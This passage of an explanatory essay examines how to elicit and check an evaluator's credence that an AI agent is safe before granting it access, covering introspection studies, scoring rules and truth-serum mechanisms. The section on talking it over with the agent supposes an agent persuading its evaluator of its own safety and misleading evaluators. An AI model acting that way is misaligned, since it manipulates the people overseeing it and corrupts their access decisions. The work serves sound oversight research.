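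If thinking about the world can create a belief, it doesn't always show what a person believed beforehand, a difficulty Gertler discusses in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* (2011). As a partial remedy, Nishi Shah and David Velleman suggest in *Doxastic Deliberation* (2005) that someone who wants to know what she already believes should ask herself the question and notice which answer comes to mind before she starts to reason. An observer could likewise ask the evaluator for an immediate answer, give her time to think, and record both answers.

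Even an immediate answer may be an opinion the person formed only when asked. An evaluator who formed an opinion of the agent weeks ago can recall it, but a developer who approved a command without reading it has no opinion of that command to recall.

An evaluator may have no settled credence while she is thinking. Liu and Price imagine that Miss Marple is 75 per cent sure that the butler did it until she learns something relevant at lunch. She spends the afternoon pacing the garden and thinking it over. It would be misleading to report then that she is still 75 per cent sure, and nobody yet knows what she will conclude. Similarly, an observer who interrupts an evaluator halfway through her thinking may get a figure that she abandons a minute later.

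For many purposes, the considered belief is the one the observer wants. If he is deciding whether to admit the agent to another system, 0.82 is more useful than 0.93 because it takes the log entry into account. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) make a similar point in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. A student choosing a video lecture would rather hear from someone who has carefully checked its sources than from someone who has watched it for 30 seconds, because a lecture can look useful at first and turn out to be full of errors. But if the observer wants to explain Tuesday's decision, or predict another that the evaluator will make just as quickly, he needs to know what she believed before he asked.

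### Quick and slow judgements

Owain Evans and colleagues measured how people's probability estimates change when they have more time. Volunteers judged how likely various statements were to be true. Some were estimation puzzles, such as whether the driving distance between London and Amsterdam is less than 371 miles, which volunteers had to judge without looking anything up. Others were claims by American politicians and journalists, which they could research online.

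Volunteers had 15 seconds to give a first probability for each puzzle, another 60 seconds to revise it, and a final 180 seconds to revise it again. For political claims, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. In total, 619 people made 18,577 judgements about the puzzles, and 594 people made 7,974 about the political claims.

People often answered 50 per cent at first, then became more confident in one direction or the other. Those who were confident from the start were less likely to change their answers. Slow judgements were significantly more accurate than quick ones, but by less than the researchers had expected.

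The researchers warn that their data have serious limitations. The volunteers could stop early, so some of the "slow" judgements took no more than 30 seconds. They were also revising an answer they had just given, which may have made them reluctant to move far from it.

If people judge agents in a similar way, an evaluator who had no idea whether an agent was safe might refuse it access with a credence of 0.5, then say 0.95 or, just as easily, 0.05 after five minutes' thought. An observer should expect the biggest changes from evaluators who were unsure when they decided.

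Instead of interviewing her, he could try to predict what she would say after thinking. Owain Evans and colleagues tried this with several algorithms. The most accurate one for the estimation puzzles pooled everyone's answers to the same question and ignored who had given them. Its typical error was about 31 percentage points, compared with 37 for always guessing 50 per cent. In this experiment, letting people think was the only good way to find out what they would conclude. The algorithms of the time could make little use of the wording of the questions, so a better one might predict more accurately.

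### Asking for reasons

An observer might also ask the evaluator why she granted access and try to infer her beliefs from her reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. On their account, people explain their behaviour using general ideas about what would plausibly cause it.

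In their best-known example, researchers pretended to run a consumer survey and asked shoppers to compare four identical pairs of stockings. *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* reports that shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had played a part.

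In the same year, Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows published an experiment that is closer to an access decision. They gave 128 students a file about a woman applying for a job as a counsellor, and varied details such as whether she was attractive, had good grades or had spilled coffee during an interview. The students rated her and said how much each detail had influenced them. Their accounts resembled the guesses of people who had not read the file, and matched the real effects only for ratings of her intelligence. But critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that the students had some insight into their own thinking.

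Researchers also dispute what the stocking experiment shows. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014) that shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one unless it seemed worse. They would then have chosen the right-hand pair because they examined it last, and they would be correct that its position was not their reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that researchers have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. Someone might be well aware of comparing the stockings without knowing what determined the result.

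*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) tested people's explanations more directly. The experimenter showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After each choice, he handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for an explanation. In three of the 15 rounds, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. When they missed a swap, participants explained why they had chosen a face that they had in fact rejected. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) compared these explanations with explanations of real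 choices and found few differences.

People do the same with opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people how far they agreed with various moral statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two of them. When participants read their answers back, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of the view they had expressed a few minutes earlier. An evaluator who misremembers her decision might argue just as fluently for one she didn't make.

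How an interviewer asks can make a large difference. *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (Petitmengin et al., 2013) repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had chosen. With this help, they noticed the swap 80 per cent of the time. *Introspective Access to Value-Based Multi-Attribute Choice Processes* (Morris et al., 2023) also found that people were fairly accurate about how much each feature of an option had influenced their choices.

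All of these experiments test whether people know why they chose something. An evaluator could be wrong about that and still know how confident she is. She may think she trusts an agent because of its test record when the real reason is its polite messages. Her credence is still 0.95, but the observer should not use her explanation to decide how much weight to give the test record.

Asking for reasons can also change the judgement. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams, which trained tasters at a consumer magazine had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the tasters, with an average correlation of 0.55. The correlation was only 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam.

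Students need not like what experts like, so this experiment alone doesn't show that giving reasons made the students' judgements worse. Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine used a better standard, the results of real basketball games, in *Effects of Reasons Analysis on the Accuracy of Predicting Basketball Games* (1999). They asked basketball fans to predict the winners, and those who analysed their reasons beforehand got fewer right than those who didn't.

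These results seem to conflict with the finding that slow judgements are more accurate. One possible explanation is that thinking helps when a problem can be broken into steps, as an estimation puzzle can, while giving reasons leads people to neglect impressions that are hard to put into words. An evaluator's opinion of an agent probably depends on both reasoning and impressions. An observer should therefore ask for her credence before asking her to explain it.

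### When the evaluator's own results affect her answer

If the observer waits to ask the evaluator until after the agent has used its access, the outcome may affect what the evaluator says about the agent. This is reasonable if the outcome is evidence about the agent. But people also seem to give an agent credit for good decisions they made themselves.

In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) reanalysed two experiments in which people searched buildings with a simulated robot. The robot entered each building first and said whether the person needed protective gear. Someone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died in the simulation, but putting it on took time. The robot's recommendations, including the mistaken ones, were scripted, so people who worked with the same version got the same advice. Any difference in their results came from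 their decisions to follow or ignore it.

Afterwards, participants rated the robot from 1 to 7 on ability, benevolence and integrity. The benevolence items included "The robot is concerned about my welfare." The integrity items covered whether the robot behaved consistently, had good values and followed sound principles. The analysis controlled for the version of the robot and for how often each person followed its advice.

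In the first study, people made 24 decisions each over three missions. In the second, they made 45 in a single mission. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for each additional correct decision.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 (159 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | +0.13 (199 people) | +0.10 |
| Integrity | +0.08 (199 people) | no significant effect |
| Ability | no significant effect (78 people) | +0.07 |

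A person in the first study who made five more correct decisions than another would therefore rate the same robot about 0.6 points higher on benevolence. The results for the other two qualities are less certain. Only 78 people in the first study completed the ability questions, too few to detect a moderate effect. In the second study, the effect on ability ratings was significant by itself, but adding people's results and compliance to the analysis did not significantly improve its predictions of those ratings (p = 0.079).

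Gurney and colleagues suggest that people who did well felt good and let the feeling influence their opinion of the robot, or that people who did badly preferred to blame the robot. The data are consistent with both explanations. The researchers also didn't assign people to do well or badly, so those who paid closer attention may have both made better decisions and seen more to like in the robot.

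An evaluator's report may suffer from the same bias. Suppose two evaluators admit identical agents, and one happens to schedule the work for a quiet day when nothing can go wrong. If she later says she is 95 per cent sure her agent is safe and the other says 85 per cent, the difference may come from how their days went. Asking both evaluators before their agents start work would avoid this problem.

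### Pleasing the questioner

People who take part in research often try to be helpful. In *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962), the psychiatrist Martin Orne describes giving people 2,000 sheets of numbers to add up, taking away their watches and saying he would return eventually. They were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours.

An evaluator may shift her answer toward what she guesses the questioner hopes to hear. If she thinks 0.85, she may say 0.95 to a questioner who built the agent and 0.75 to one who works in security. She might also give the company's official view, which she accepts for her job without believing it.

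In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth measured how much people change their behaviour when they guess what an experimenter wants. They told participants in standard economic experiments what result they were hoping for. A mild hint changed the average response by about 0.13 standard deviations, while saying that a certain choice would do the researchers a favour changed it by about 0.6. An observer will probably distort an evaluator's report only slightly if he keeps his opinion to himself, but a lot if he makes it obvious. He could also pay her for accuracy, which would give her a reason not to flatter him.

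The question itself may give the evaluator an idea she didn't have before. Gurney and colleagues point out that asking whether a robot was benevolent could prompt people to think of it as having human qualities. Someone who had regarded the robot as a tool might then rate its kindness because she was asked to. "How likely is it that this agent will misuse its access?" is a safer question than "Do you trust it?", because it names an event and doesn't suggest that the agent is like a friend.

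### Talking it over with the agent

An evaluator who wants to think carefully about an AI agent may talk to it. The conversation can give her evidence only to the extent that safe and unsafe agents would answer differently. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.80 that the agent is safe, and that 95 per cent of safe agents and 80 per cent of unsafe ones would reassure her when she asks about their intentions. If the agent reassures her, Bayes' rule raises her credence only to 0.76/(0.76 + 0.16), or about 0.83.

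She may become much more confident than that. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI systems change people's minds. They studied 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI system that was trying to win support for it, and rated it again. The conversations lasted about 14 minutes. People in a control group discussed a neutral topic with an AI system.

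| Who made the case | Change in support, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| AI systems, in the first two studies | 13.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions, who had prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. They still did worse than the AI systems, even after another round of coaching. In a separate test, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to an AI system gave 21p more, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 7p more.

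The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they can provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of its claims were false (r = 0.05).

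If a conversation with an agent raised an evaluator's credence by 13.9 points, from 0.80 to 0.94, her credence would pass her threshold of 0.9 and be well above the 0.83 that the evidence supports. This is only an illustration, because the study measured support for policies, and no AI system in it argued for its own safety. An evaluator may also be more suspicious of an agent that stands to gain from persuading her. But the participants couldn't reliably tell when a claim was false, and an evaluator judging an agent's statements about itself faces the same difficulty.

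Her report after such a conversation could be sincere. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI systems still had a detectable effect. They argue that this is hard to explain if people had just been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The argument is strongest for the part of the effect that lasted. Among the 2,782 people who answered again, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Some of the original change could have been politeness. But people did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine, so politeness alone would not explain why the AI systems did better.

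The decline also matters when an observer asks an evaluator about an agent just after she has talked to it. If her confidence fades as quickly as support for these policies did, the figure she gives will be a poor guide to what she believes months later, when the agent may still have its access. The observer can learn more by also asking her before the conversation and by finding out what the agent told her.

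### Can she predict her own decision?

Some philosophers think a person cannot give a useful probability for her own decision while she is still deliberating. Wolfgang Spohn defended a version of this thesis in 1977, and Isaac Levi called it "deliberation crowds out prediction". On their view, an evaluator who is deciding whether to grant access has no use for a credence that she will grant it.

One of their arguments concerns betting. Suppose granting access has an expected utility of 5 for her and refusing is worth 0. If someone offers her a ticket for 4 that pays 10 if she refuses, she should buy it and refuse, which leaves her with 6. If the ticket costs 0.4 and pays 1, she should turn it down and grant access, because buying it and refusing would leave her with only 0.6. The price is 40 per cent of the prize in both cases, yet she should take only the first bet. As Rabinowicz explains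 in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, her willingness to bet depends on the net gain and on how much she values the option, so the odds don't reveal a betting rate. If a credence is a betting rate, she has no credence about her own choice.

A second argument is that such a credence would be useless. To choose well, she needs to know how good the result of each option is likely to be, which doesn't depend on how likely she is to choose it. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi explains that he and Spohn claim that probabilities for one's options are useless in deliberation, not that having them is contradictory in itself.

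Alan Hájek rejects the thesis in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He argues that a person who is deliberating is uncertain about what she will do, and that probability is the best theory of uncertainty we have. Her colleagues may be 80 per cent sure that she will grant access, and she usually has more evidence than they do, so it would be odd if she alone could have no credence about it. She would also have no credence about other things that depend on her choice. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq when his wife will worry only if he goes to Iraq. If he can have no credence that he will go to Iraq, he can have none that his wife will worry.

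Liu and Price think both sides are partly right, and that transparency explains why. If an evaluator is still deciding whether to grant access and someone asks her whether she will, she will normally treat this as the question of whether to grant it. She can't make up her mind and, at the same time, investigate herself as a colleague would. But she may remember what she expected to do yesterday, and a tentative decision can give her a credence about what she will do. Liu and Price suggest much of the dispute is about whether to call such states credences.

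The thesis usually has no bearing on whether an evaluator can say how likely it is that an agent is safe, because the agent's safety is not one of her own acts. It matters only if the agent's behaviour depends on what she decides. Take the earlier example, in which she thinks the agent will behave safely with probability 0.97 if she refuses access and 0.85 if she grants it. If her credence that she will grant access is g, her overall credence that it will behave safely is

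0.85g + 0.97(1 − g) = 0.97 − 0.12g.

When g is 0.5, this is 0.91. If Levi and Spohn are right that g has no value while she is deliberating, the overall figure has no value either, just as Hájek would have no credence that his wife will worry. If Hájek is right, the figure exists but changes as she makes up her mind, even though she learns nothing new about the agent. In both cases, the observer should ask her how likely the agent is to behave safely if she grants access, and how likely if she refuses. She can answer both questions without predicting her own choice, and she should compare the first answer with her threshold of 0.9.

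## Can payment make people state what they believe?

An evaluator who simply answers a question about an agent loses nothing by exaggerating or by saying what the questioner wants to hear. An observer can pay her for accuracy, but some payment rules reward exaggeration. Suppose he asks her for the probability that the agent is safe and offers her $100, minus $1 for every percentage point between her answer and the truth, which counts as 100 if the agent is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. If she thinks the probability is 70% and says so, she has a 70% chance of losing $30 and a 30% chance of losing $70, for an average loss of $42. If she answers 100%, her average loss is only $30, so she earns more on average by claiming to be certain.

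A payment scheme is a proper scoring rule if someone who wants the highest expected payment does best by reporting exactly her credence. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It penalises the square of the error. If her report is r, the penalty is (1 − r)² if the agent is safe and r² if it is not. With a credence of p, her expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

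Her report doesn't affect the last term, so the expected penalty is lowest when r = p. The table shows the penalties for someone with a credence of 0.7.

| Report | Penalty if safe | Penalty if unsafe | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, quote de Finetti's description of such rules as devices that "oblige each participant to express his true feelings". But the incentive to avoid small misreports is weak, since misreporting by 0.1 raises the expected penalty by only 0.01.

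### Paying in chances of a prize

The quadratic rule also relies on the evaluator being risk-neutral. Suppose the observer pays her $100, less $100 times the penalty, and her credence that the agent is safe is 0.95. An honest report earns her $99.75 if the agent is safe but only $9.75 if it is unsafe. If her utility is the square root of the payment, her best report is about 0.895, which earns $98.90 if the agent is safe and $19.90 if it is unsafe. She gives up 85 cents if the agent is safe to gain about $10 if it is unsafe. If she had granted the agent access using a credence threshold of 0.9, an observer who took this report at face value would conclude that she had acted against her own belief.

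Hossain and Okui proposed a solution to this problem in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009, published 2013). The observer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the evaluator wins a fixed prize if her quadratic penalty is smaller than that number. Her chance of winning is therefore 1 minus the penalty. An evaluator who honestly reports a credence of 0.7 that the agent is safe has a 91 per cent chance of winning if it is safe and a 51 per cent chance if it is unsafe. Weighted by her credence, her overall chance is 79 per cent, which is higher than any other report would give her.

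She can now only win or lose the prize, so her attitude to risk no longer matters, as long as she prefers a higher chance of winning to a lower one. Sandroni and Shmaya point out that the same conversion works for any proper scoring rule whose payments have upper and lower limits.

A 1999 experiment by Reinhard Selten and colleagues gave some reason to doubt that this would work in practice. People who received lottery tickets behaved less like risk-neutral bettors than people who received money. Hossain and Okui tested their rule on 153 students in Japan, who knew how many of the 100 balls in an urn were each colour and had to report the chance of drawing a particular colour. Their reports were closer to the true probability under the binarized rule than under the quadratic one.

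### Matching the agent against a lottery

Another method builds on the choice between betting on an agent and betting on an urn. The evaluator reports her credence r that the agent is safe, and the observer draws a number x at random between 0 and 1. If x is below r, the evaluator bets on the agent and wins the prize if it is safe. Otherwise, she enters a lottery that gives her the prize with probability x.

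Suppose her credence is 0.7 but she reports 0.9. If x is 0.8, she bets on the agent, with a 0.7 chance of winning, when she could have had a lottery with a 0.8 chance. If she instead reports 0.5 and x is 0.6, she gets the lottery, with a 0.6 chance of winning, when she would have preferred the 0.7 chance from betting on the agent. An honest report always gives her the better of the two.

According to *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice*, David Grether first proposed this method in 1981, though the idea comes from Savage, and Edi Karni studied it formally in 2009. Like the binarized rule, it doesn't require the evaluator to be risk-neutral, but its incentives are even weaker. Misreporting by 0.1 lowers her chance of winning by only half a percentage point.

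The method also assumes that the evaluator doesn't care whether her prize depends on the agent or on the lottery. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* reports an experiment in which non-monetary concerns, including a desire for control, substantially distorted people's stated beliefs. For example, an evaluator who enjoys betting on her own judgement might overstate her credence to make that bet more likely.

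### Do people respond to the incentives?

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule on a question whose answer the participants already knew. They told students the probability (for example, 8 in 10) that a computer would select a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them how likely red was. They told everyone that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning the $8 prize, but gave each group of about 60 students different details about the payment.

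| What the students learned about the payment | False reports | False reports when the probability was not 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A description of the procedure, without the chances | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy gave the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |

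Telling students exactly how the incentives worked made them less honest. Another group began with only the assurance about accuracy, but after each round they saw the chances they had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two.

Students who knew the probability that the urn was red tended to move their reports towards 0.5. When that probability is 0.8, an honest report gives a 96 per cent chance of winning if the urn is red and 36 per cent if it is blue. Reporting 0.7 changes these to 91 and 51 per cent. This reduces the overall chance of winning from 84 to 83 per cent, but it looks attractive because it gives up 5 points if the urn is red to gain 15 if it is blue. One student explained that reporting 0.5 guaranteed a 75 per cent chance of the prize.

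The calculator helped, so part of the problem was that students couldn't combine the two chances. Danz and colleagues estimate that this difficulty accounts for about a quarter of the false reports made when the probability was not 0.5. They attribute another 38 per cent to the task itself, such as confusion about the question, and the rest to other features of the incentives, such as a wish to hedge. The binarized rule was designed to remove the effect of attitudes to risk, but students' attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported, so they don't seem to explain these errors.

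In another test, 162 people chose from the same pairs of chances without being asked about any belief. Most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance, and usually took a more even one instead. This is strong evidence that the incentives themselves are the problem, because there was no belief to misreport.

The results may not apply to an evaluator's credence, because repeating a number one has just read is different from reporting an opinion. Danz and colleagues addressed this by repeating a well-known study of confidence, in which people competed at adding numbers and then estimated their own rank. When participants were not given details of the payment, men put their chance of coming first about 15 percentage points higher than women with similar results did. When participants were given the details, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. The men's reports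 had been further from the centre, and the details moved them closer to it. A company that used this payment rule to compare two teams of evaluators could likewise miss a real difference in their confidence.

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull towards the centre, but it reanalyses the original data, so it doesn't show that the effect would appear with new participants.

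An observer could tell evaluators that honesty pays best without giving the details of the incentive. This produced the most accurate reports in the experiment, but Danz and colleagues are uncomfortable recommending an incentive that works best when people can't see it. The result also raises the question of whether the money has any effect. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which payment improved reports, but 190 Research Blog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a study in which Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the binarized rule and lottery matching with unpaid questions. Their results suggest that the theoretical advantages of payment don't always lead to better data.

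Danz and colleagues also suggest asking a simpler question when an exact figure isn't necessary, such as whether a belief exceeds some cutoff. For an access decision with a threshold of 0.9, the observer could let the evaluator choose between a prize if the agent is safe and a 90 per cent chance of the same prize. If her credence is 0.97, choosing the lottery lowers her chance of winning by 7 percentage points. Under the binarized rule, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.97 would lower it by only half a point. The simple choice gives her a much stronger reason to be honest, and the observer still learns whether her belief fits her decision.

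### When the evaluator has something at stake

Paying in chances of a prize doesn't solve the problem of state-dependent utility. An evaluator who has granted an agent access may lose her bonus if the agent misuses that access, so she has a reason to understate her credence that the agent will behave well and use the prize as insurance.

Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, derives the size of the distortion under the binarized rule:

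reported odds = true odds × (value of the prize if safe ÷ value of the prize if unsafe).

Suppose the evaluator admitted the agent with a credence of 0.95 that it is safe, or odds of 19 to 1, and the prize is worth three times as much to her if it is unsafe. She will report odds of 19/3 to 1, or a credence of about 0.86. Another evaluator with the same credence who refused access has no bonus at risk and will report 0.95. The observer would wrongly conclude that the evaluator who admitted the agent trusted it less than the one who refused it.

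Hossain and Okui acknowledge that their rule fails when people have a personal stake in the event, but say this may not matter much in a laboratory, where people probably don't care about the colour of a ball. Someone who controls access to a company's systems normally does have a stake. Experimenters can discourage hedging between two paid tasks by paying for only one, chosen at random, but an observer can't cancel an evaluator's bonus in the same way.

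Tsakas offers a test that uses one extra choice to show whether a report is too high or too low. The observer must be able to make the event slightly more likely. Suppose the evaluator has reported how likely the agent is to go a month without misusing its access, and the observer can pay for a security patch that makes misuse harder. The observer offers the evaluator a choice between two coin tosses.

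| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | She wins the prize and he installs the patch | Neither |
| Option B | She wins the prize | He installs the patch |

Both options give her an even chance of the prize and an even chance of the patch, but only A awards them together. If the prize is worth more to her when the agent behaves well, she will choose A, because the patch makes good behaviour more likely. The same preference would have led her to overstate her credence. If the prize is worth more to her when the agent misuses its access, she will choose B, and her report was too low. If she is indifferent between A and B, she reported honestly.

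For example, suppose the patch would raise her credence in good behaviour from 0.95 to 0.97, and the prize is worth 1 to her if the agent behaves well and 3 if it doesn't. Winning is worth 0.95 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.10 without the patch and 0.97 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.06 with it, so she chooses B. The observer needs to know only that the patch helps, not any of these numbers.

The test doesn't show how far her report is from her belief. It also requires that the patch matter to her only because it makes misuse less likely, which would be false if the patch also slowed her work. The observer should pay her for either the report or the coin toss, chosen at random, and install the patch only if the coin toss calls for it. Otherwise, she might take the possible patch into account when reporting her original credence.

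Tsakas's examples are all future events, such as an election or a company's bankruptcy. Although a patch can change what an agent does next month, it can't change whether the agent would have misused access before the patch, given the chance.

### When nobody learns whether the agent was safe

Every payment described so far depends on the observer finding out whether the agent is safe. He may never find out, because an agent that has done no harm may still be unsafe. In that case, he can't calculate the evaluator's penalty.

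An observer who pays an evaluator for accuracy might count the agent as safe if nobody detects any misuse within a year. But the evaluator then does best by reporting the probability that nobody will detect misuse. Suppose her credence that the agent is safe is 0.7, and she thinks an unsafe agent has a one-in-three chance of misusing its access and being caught that year. The probability that nobody detects misuse is 0.7 + 0.3 × (2/3) = 0.9, so she will report 0.9. If the observer takes this as her credence that the agent is safe, he will overestimate it by 0.2.

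It is better to ask openly about an event that someone can check, such as "Will the agent open any file outside its assigned folder in the next 30 days, according to the system log?" The question should name the act, the period and the record that will settle it. If safe agents never open such files, the evaluator's reported probability that the agent won't is an upper limit on her credence that it is safe. To calculate that credence exactly, the observer also needs to know how likely she thinks an unsafe agent is to open one, and can pay her for accuracy on that question only if someone eventually identifies the unsafe agents.

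The event she predicts must also be possible whatever she decides. If she refuses access, the agent can't misuse it, so her prediction about what it would have done remains untested. The observer could pay her only when she grants access, or let the agent try the same task in an isolated copy of the system. This works even after a refusal, but it shows only how the agent behaves in the copy. In either case, someone other than the evaluator should keep the log, because she would have a financial reason to overlook a breach she had predicted wouldn't happen.

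### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Dražen Prelec, a psychologist and economist at MIT, published a method of rewarding honest answers when nobody can check them. Sandroni and Shmaya illustrate it with the question of whether Picasso was the best painter of the 20th century. Prelec called the method the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives her own answer and predicts what percentage of the others will give each answer. Her answer earns

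log(share of people who gave it ÷ average share that people predicted for it),

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than people expected. Another part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

The method relies on a person's own opinion being evidence of what others think. Suppose a large group of evaluators examine the same agent, and beforehand they all think it equally likely that 40 per cent or 10 per cent of them will end up believing it is unsafe. By Bayes' rule, an evaluator who comes to believe it is unsafe should predict that 34 per cent of the others agree, while one who believes it is safe should predict that 22 per cent think it is unsafe.

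If 40 per cent answer "unsafe", the average prediction is about 26 per cent, so "unsafe" scores log(0.40/0.26), or about 0.42. "Safe" is less common than people predicted and scores −0.20. If only 10 per cent answer "unsafe", that answer scores −0.83 and "safe" scores 0.16. Each evaluator weights the two cases by how likely she thinks they are, which gives the following expected scores.

| What she believes | Expected score if she answers "unsafe" | Expected score if she answers "safe" |
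|---|---|---|
| The agent is unsafe | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| The agent is safe | −0.33 | 0.02 |

Both kinds of evaluator do best by being honest, even though those who think the agent is unsafe know they are probably in the minority. A payment for agreeing with the majority would have led those evaluators to say "safe".

MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* lists applications to artistic judgements, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts. The method would be harder to use for access decisions. Prelec's proof assumes a very large group of people who start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, update them by Bayes' rule and expect one another to answer honestly, whereas most access decisions have one evaluator, or a few with different backgrounds.

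The method can also penalise someone for answering truthfully when she has information that nobody else has. Suppose an evaluator thought the agent was safe until she found a hidden flaw that her colleagues couldn't have seen. She now thinks it is unsafe, but her discovery is no evidence that others agree, so she still predicts that 22 per cent will answer "unsafe". Her expected score is −0.33 if she tells the truth and 0.02 if she says "safe", so the payment encourages her to hide what the observer would probably most like to know.

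The scores can also sustain dishonest answers. If everyone swapped "safe" and "unsafe" in their answers and adjusted their predictions to match, nobody would gain by being the only one to answer honestly. Strangers are unlikely to coordinate like this, but evaluators who work together could agree on what to say.

Evaluators with a stake outside the study may still misreport their beliefs. For example, someone who wants the agent admitted may accept a lower score for their own report to help it. Attitudes to risk can also affect what people report. Sandroni and Shmaya show that paying in chances of a prize can address this, but Prelec's logarithmic score is unbounded, so it must first be replaced by a similar bounded score. *Collective Revelation* presents another mechanism that rewards truthful judgements when the correct answer is unknown, and claims to be the first that also adjusts for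 some experts being better informed than others.

An evaluator who honestly answers "safe" could have a credence of 0.6 or 0.99. An observer who wants to compare her answer with an access decision should put the decision's threshold in the question: "Is the probability that this agent is safe at least 90 per cent?" The truth serum can also reward a sincere answer to this question, but that answer may still be wrong. If the agent has misled all the evaluators in the same way, they can all honestly say yes.

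## Which should be believed when a person's words and decision disagree?

An evaluator grants an agent full access, then says it is 60 per cent likely to be safe. With the payoffs used so far, she gains 10 if the agent is safe and loses 90 if it is unsafe, so she should grant access only if her credence that it is safe is at least 0.9. At 0.6, granting access has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 90 = −30, while refusing has an expected utility of 0.

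### Four explanations

The evaluator may misreport her belief. She may be 95 per cent sure that the agent is safe but say 60 because the questioner works in security, or because the rule that pays her for accuracy makes middling answers look attractive.

The observer may be wrong about her utilities. If her credence that the agent is safe is 0.6, granting access is justified when 0.6 times the gain from a safe agent is at least 0.4 times the loss from an unsafe one, so the loss can be at most 1.5 times the gain. If she would gain 10 from a safe agent, this explanation works only if she would lose no more than 15 from an unsafe one, perhaps because another department would pay for the damage.

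The decision may not have come from her belief. She may have clicked the wrong button, or felt awkward about refusing, as some students did when they opened a dormitory door for a robot.

Or her belief may have changed between the decision and the question, perhaps because she read a worrying incident report.

Three checks can help the observer tell these apart. He can offer her a choice between a prize if the agent is safe and a 75 per cent chance of the same prize. He can ask her to decide, on the same terms, about an agent from a batch of which she knows 60 out of 100 are safe. And he can look at how she handled the original agent's other requests with the same stakes, before and after her statement.

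| Explanation | Bet on the agent, or a 75% lottery? | Agent known to be 60% likely to be safe | Other requests from the original agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her report is wrong | Agent | Refuses | Grants before and after |
| Her utilities are different | Lottery | Grants | Grants before and after |
| She made a slip | Lottery | Refuses | Refuses before and after |
| Her belief changed | Lottery | Refuses | Grants before, refuses after |

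These checks can fail. Someone who approves everything out of habit will also admit the agent from the batch, and so look like someone with little to lose. A planted request that nobody should approve, like the one Anthropic gave its testers, would reveal the habit. The bet is informative only if the prize is worth the same to her whether or not the agent is safe. Two explanations can also be partly true at once. If her credence is 0.75 and her loss is 30, her threshold is 30/40 = 0.75, so both her report and the observer's table are inaccurate.

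### Games with known payoffs

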